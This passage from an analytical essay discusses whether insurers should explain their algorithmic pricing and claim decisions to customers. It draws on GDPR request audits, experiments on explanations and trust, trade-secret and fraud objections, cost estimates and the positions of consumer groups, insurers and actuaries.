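A separate argument appeals to reciprocity. Insurers justify the customer's duty of disclosure by their need for information to price the risk. Customers cannot see how the insurer's software treats them, so an insurer that demands openness arguably owes some in return.

English law once described the duty of disclosure as mutual. In *Carter v Boehm* (1766), Lord Mansfield said that good faith forbids either side to exploit what it privately knows. For example, he said, an insurer that covered a ship's voyage knowing the ship had already arrived would have to return the premium.

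The insurer in that example hid a fact about the risk, not its method of setting the premium. Opponents of a wider duty can add that only the customer knows whether the roof leaks, whereas anyone can judge a price by comparing it with other insurers' prices. This seems a fair reply to a demand for the whole tariff, but it is less convincing for data about the customer. An insurer may find a water damage claim in an industry register that the customer does not know is there, and the register may have attributed a stranger's leak to them. Reciprocity therefore supports disclosing the data behind a decision more strongly than disclosing the multipliers.

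*Explaining automated decision-making* (Dexe, Franke and colleagues, 2022) argues that insurers have a good commercial reason to answer questions openly. They depend on trust, because customers pay now for a promise that the insurer may have to keep years later.

### What insurers sent to customers who asked

Dexe and his co-authors also tested insurers' openness. Between December 2018 and May 2021, 26 volunteers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden each asked their own home insurer how it set their premium. They cited the GDPR's right to meaningful information and asked for either formulas or a description in words. The researchers used only one customer per insurer, because several identical requests might have alerted the company and changed its answers.

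| Insurer's response | Number of insurers |
|---|---|
| No reply | 2 |
| Reply that named no pricing factor | 3 |
| Factors named, without saying how any of them affects the price | 17 |
| Explanation of how at least one factor affects the price | 4 |

Address was the most commonly named factor. Some replies were useful even though they did not explain the method. One Danish insurer listed facts it had recorded, such as two residents and a hard roof, along with the exact discounts it had applied. A customer could check these facts. A Swedish insurer explained that young customers might pay more and long-standing customers without claims might pay less.

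Other insurers disputed that the right applied. A Finnish company wrote that pricing is "not a decision, but an offer", and a Polish one said that its software played only a supporting role. The customers had no way to check whether these statements were true.

The law was also unclear. Dexe and colleagues point out that the Swedish, Polish and Finnish versions of the GDPR seem to extend the right to more automated decisions than the English version does. If the narrower reading is correct, some insurers disclosed more than they had to. The researchers could confidently identify only three insurers that had broken the GDPR, two that never replied and a Swedish one that took too long. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance*, Dexe, Ledendal and Franke (2020) had judged that at least three of the same seven Swedish replies were probably too late.

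In spring 2021, researchers in Germany watched 12 people send similar requests to their household insurers, 11 companies in all. None of the participants had used the right before, and several struggled to find out where to send the request. One insurer described customers' data rights only in a multi-page PDF linked from its privacy page.

One insurer never answered a customer's data protection request. When he called after two months, he learned that nobody read the mailbox the company had listed for such requests. Another insurer took more than four months to reply, and two cited trade secrets. One company sent a consent form for advertising, and another sent all the personal data it held but did not mention automated decisions.

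Two participants with the same insurer received different answers. One got a list of factors. The other learned that the company sets a rate for each insured risk according to the tariff zone, multiplies it by the floor area, subtracts discounts and adds tax. The quality of the answer apparently depended on which employee handled the request.

At least one German insurer answered well. It listed the information it had used and gave figures for the weight of individual factors, so the customer could consider what to change. A useful explanation was therefore possible for an ordinary household policy, but most of the other companies did not provide one.

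The problem extends beyond insurance. In *Please understand we cannot provide further information*, Wulf and Seizov (2022) asked 100 companies and public bodies, including six insurers, how they used algorithms to process the researchers' data. Only 46 wrote a reply tailored to the request, and 32 just copied or pointed to their privacy policy. Half of the replies used clear language. Fifteen organisations exchanged four to eight messages with the researchers before giving a final answer.

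The two insurance audits are strong evidence that the legal right often failed to produce an explanation. They measured what companies sent but didn't record whether anyone corrected a mistake or paid less as a result, so they provide little evidence about what a customer could achieve with a good explanation.

The insurers also answered before the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, so their answers may have improved since. ASIC's later review of quotes and renewal notices in Australia gives little reason to expect that insurers will explain prices unprompted. The Australian customers had not asked for an explanation, and the GDPR did not apply to them.

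### Whether explanations improve understanding, trust and appeals

In the British study of invented loan decisions, a list of factors helped people notice wrong data but not bad reasoning. People who saw all the available data judged 82% of the decisions correctly. The three groups that learned more about how the algorithm worked scored three to seven percentage points lower, but were 12 to 16 points more likely to consider the information sufficient.

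About 85% of people in those three groups, however, could identify the most important factor, compared with 67% of those who saw only the data. People can evidently know what an algorithm relies on without knowing when it is wrong. Belton and colleagues gave every group an explanation, so their experiment cannot show whether a list of factors is better than no explanation.

This is a problem for the argument from contestability. Customers can already get their data without an explanation, so an explanation should add value mainly by revealing bad reasoning. In this experiment, more detail about the algorithm did the most harm to people's ability to spot bad reasoning. The result may not carry over to insurance, though, because the loan applicants' files were short enough to check in full. A customer with a long driving record might need a list of factors to find the entry that mattered.

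*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared people who received no explanation with people who received importance scores for each factor, a counterfactual with a single changed value, or a counterfactual with a range of values. Only the ranges significantly improved participants' understanding of the model and the trust they demonstrated in a later task.

In the household example, a single-value counterfactual might be "With an excess of €500, you would pay €405". A range might be "With any excess from €500 to €1,000, you would pay less than €410". The range gives the customer a better idea of how the price changes with the excess, and an insurer could produce it by running the model several more times. Its advantage in this one experiment is a reason to test it on policyholders, but isn't yet enough to justify requiring it by law.

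Other experiments measured how well people felt they understood. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants rated charts about a model's decisions, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Given the British results, these higher ratings do not show that participants could have spotted an error.

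In *Information That Matters* (2024), 24 people asked questions about an automated decision system. Before receiving any answers, only four said they did not understand the system well. Afterwards, some rated their understanding higher and others lower. A lower rating could even be progress if it means someone noticed a gap in their knowledge.

Greater trust is also a doubtful goal, because it makes people less likely to challenge a wrong decision. Fernandes Machado and Huang cite research showing that people often rely too heavily on algorithms until they see one make a mistake, and then become much less willing to rely on it. Many model-based recommendations are unreliable, so an insurer that promises a saving that never arrives could lose more trust than one that gives no advice.

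None of these experiments followed real customers through an appeal. Challenging an invented loan decision takes a few seconds, whereas a real appeal may take weeks and require a doctor's letter. Federal rules require Medicare Advantage insurers to give reasons for a denial, but few denials lead to an appeal. Reasons alone do not seem to make appeals common, although even fewer people might appeal without them.

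### Trade secrets and gaming

In the audits, insurers most often objected that their pricing methods are trade secrets. But Dexe and colleagues found that companies citing confidentiality were not necessarily less forthcoming than others, because some withheld only their formulas and answered the other questions.

The objection that explanations would reveal an insurer's pricing to competitors is weak for a simple online tariff, because competitors can already work out the pricing from quotes. Suppose a tariff multiplies together 20 factors, each with 10 possible values. A competitor needs one quote for a reference customer and nine more for each factor, or 181 in total, to work out every multiplier. The researchers who first audited Italian car insurance for the effect of birthplace collected about a hundred times as many quotes.

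A boosted model is harder to copy from quotes because the effect of each factor depends on the others, and 20 factors with 10 values each allow 10²⁰ combinations. But a single explanation describes only one of those combinations, so it reveals little about the rest. Insurers have a better case for secrecy when a competitor cannot enter the relevant information into a quote form, as with a risk score the insurer developed itself. Even then, insurers could disclose the customer's score and its effect on the price without revealing how they calculate the score.

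Another objection is that customers who know what lowers the price will give false answers. If parking in a garage reduces a €400 premium by 10%, some people who park on the street will claim to use one. If 100 of 1,000 street parkers do so, the insurer loses €4,000 in premiums and may recover it by charging honest customers more.

Secrecy does little to stop applicants and policyholders from gaming an insurer's pricing. Anyone who fills in an online form can change the answer about parking and see the price fall. Applicants for life insurance hardly need an explanation to know that smoking raises the premium, and many already hide their smoking under accelerated underwriting. Insurers prevent such lies more effectively by checking answers, for example with a laboratory test. Some gaming is also desirable, because a driver who brakes more gently to earn a discount becomes safer.

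A right to an explanation should have an exception for fraud detection. If an insurer told claimants that it investigates any theft reported within 30 days after the policy was bought, dishonest ones would wait until day 31. But the insurer can keep that rule secret and still tell a customer that it denied the claim because the invoice is dated before the policy started. The customer needs this fact to contest the denial, and disclosing it does little to help others commit fraud.

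### Overload and cost

Useful information can be hard to find in a long disclosure. The replies Wulf and Seizov received averaged 2,379 words when they included the attached or linked policies, and the longest exceeded 19,000. In ASIC's survey, 48% of motorists said they had read their whole quote, but only 16% said they had read the whole product disclosure statement. The sample explanation given earlier for the €450 premium is about 120 words long and would fit on a quote.

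People want different amounts of detail. Wulf and Seizov surveyed 835 British adults, and 44% wanted to know the basic logic of an algorithm and the personal data it used. Another 15% wanted the computer code as well, while 21% wanted to know only that a company was using an algorithm. An insurer could satisfy most of them with a short explanation and more detail on request.

Belton and colleagues found that stating the exact decision rule made people less likely to challenge a bad decision, even when the rule was given in a short table, so shorter explanations would not solve the problem. An insurer could try asking customers directly whether it has overlooked anything relevant. This might prompt them to question the rule as well as the data, but it would need testing.

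The cost depends heavily on whether customers have to ask. In the earlier example, 50 of an insurer's 10,000 customers each paid €90 too much because of other people's claims. If an employee needs half an hour to write each explanation, at a cost of €20, and a random 1% of customers request one, the insurer spends €2,000 on 100 replies. Those 100 customers would include an average of 0.5 who were overcharged, so the expected correction is worth €45.

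Now suppose the insurer prints each customer's recorded claims on the renewal notice, and half of the 50 spot the mistake. Together they save €2,250 a year. The extra printing costs almost nothing, because the software already has these records when it calculates the price. To show how much a claim adds to the price, the insurer only has to run the model again without that claim.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations on request, because customers with a false claim on file may see their price jump and be more likely to ask. But requests seem to be rare. In Wulf and Seizov's survey, which covered companies of all kinds, not just insurers, 13% of respondents did not know they could ask companies about their data and 77% had never felt the need to. Of the 10% who had asked, about seven in ten were satisfied with the answer.

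Cost is therefore a reasonable objection to individually written letters, but not to a few automatic lines on a notice. But refusals and denied claims are fewer than quotes and matter more, so half an hour of an employee's time explaining each one is easier to justify.

### Alternatives to individual explanation

An individual explanation suits some problems much better than others.

| Problem | Individual explanation | Tests by a supervisor | Published rating factors | Limits on data use |
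|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's claim on the customer's record | Can reveal it | Usually miss it | Do not reveal it | Do not prevent it |
| A surcharge for birthplace | Reveals it if complete | Can find it | Reveal it if complete | Can ban it |
| Postcode as a proxy for ethnicity | Does not reveal it | Can find it with data on ethnicity | Do not reveal it | May shift it to other factors |
| A higher price for customers unlikely to leave | Reveals it if complete | Can find it | Reveal it if complete | Can ban it |

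Outcome testing means comparing the prices, refusals or denials that different groups receive. BEUC wants supervisors to audit algorithms regularly and to approve the riskiest ones before insurers use them. Prior approval could prevent harm, but it would also delay improvements, since an insurer that revises its model every few months might have to wait for approval each time.

Published rating factors let outsiders ask questions that individual customers would not think of. British insurers had based prices partly on customers' web browsers and where they shopped, according to an FCA study that BEUC cites. A journalist would notice "web browser" on a public list. In Belgium, where insurers must publish such lists, the financial supervisor regularly tests whether the criteria are objective, and the authorities can ban criteria that harm consumers.

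BEUC also wants insurers to publish the price differences between their customers. An insurer might have to report, for example, that customers who have been with it for ten years pay 40% more than new customers for the same cover. This would reveal a loyalty penalty without any customer having to understand the model. But average differences need careful adjustment, because long-standing customers may also live in older houses.

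A collective complaint can help policyholders who never complain or ask for an explanation themselves. In 2018 the charity Citizens Advice made a super-complaint, a British procedure that lets designated consumer bodies demand an official response to a problem in a market. The charity estimated that one in three home insurance customers could be paying up to 70% more than new customers. The Financial Conduct Authority investigated, confirmed many of the findings and eventually banned insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones. This took more than three years, but the ban protected every home and motor customer at renewal.

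Individual explanations can supply evidence for such complaints. If 500 customers sent their explanations to a consumer group, the group could compare them and find a surcharge that none of the customers would have recognised as unusual. This helps even if customers do not understand their explanations, but it requires insurers to answer consistently, which the German company with two customers in the audit failed to do.

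Legislators can also restrict which factors insurers may use, and a customer does not need an explanation of a prohibited factor. By 2017 at least 20 US states had banned price optimisation, according to BEUC. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government, proposed that insurers should use personal data for individual pricing only if the data have a clear causal relationship with the risk. It also wanted to cap the difference between prices based on personalised and non-personalised risk assessments.

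A strict causal test would go too far, however, because it could exclude claims history, one of the more defensible rating factors. A past leak, for example, is a sign of old pipes but does not cause the next leak. Removing accurate factors can also cause adverse selection. A ban makes most sense for factors such as willingness to pay, which are unrelated to expected claims.

### The positions of consumer groups, insurers and actuaries

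BEUC wants customers to have a right to a clear explanation of how the insurer made a decision, and to object to it and get a second opinion. It wants public audits and a ban on price optimisation in addition to these rights. Its paper dates from 2020, before the AI Act and the 2025 ruling, but the audits of insurers' replies support its view that customers should not have to rely on individual rights alone.

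Insurance Europe argued in 2025 that existing EU rules already protect consumers comprehensively. It said that under the GDPR, customers who are unhappy with a fully automated premium can ask for a human to review it. This is hard to reconcile with the Finnish insurer's argument that a price is not a decision. Insurance Europe stressed transparency but did not mention a right to an explanation of the premium. A customer who does not know why the premium is high can hardly tell the reviewer what to reconsider.

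Actuaries have also asked for explanations, at least as a matter of professional practice. Fernandes Machado and Huang quote a 2021 report from the Society of Actuaries, a North American professional body, which calls on practitioners to make sure that the people a model affects can get an explanation of its inputs and outputs. The European actuaries' association, by contrast, wanted lighter expectations for GLMs. That may be sensible for technical documentation, but it is a weak reason to tell customers less, because a simple multiplicative tariff is the easiest kind of model to explain.
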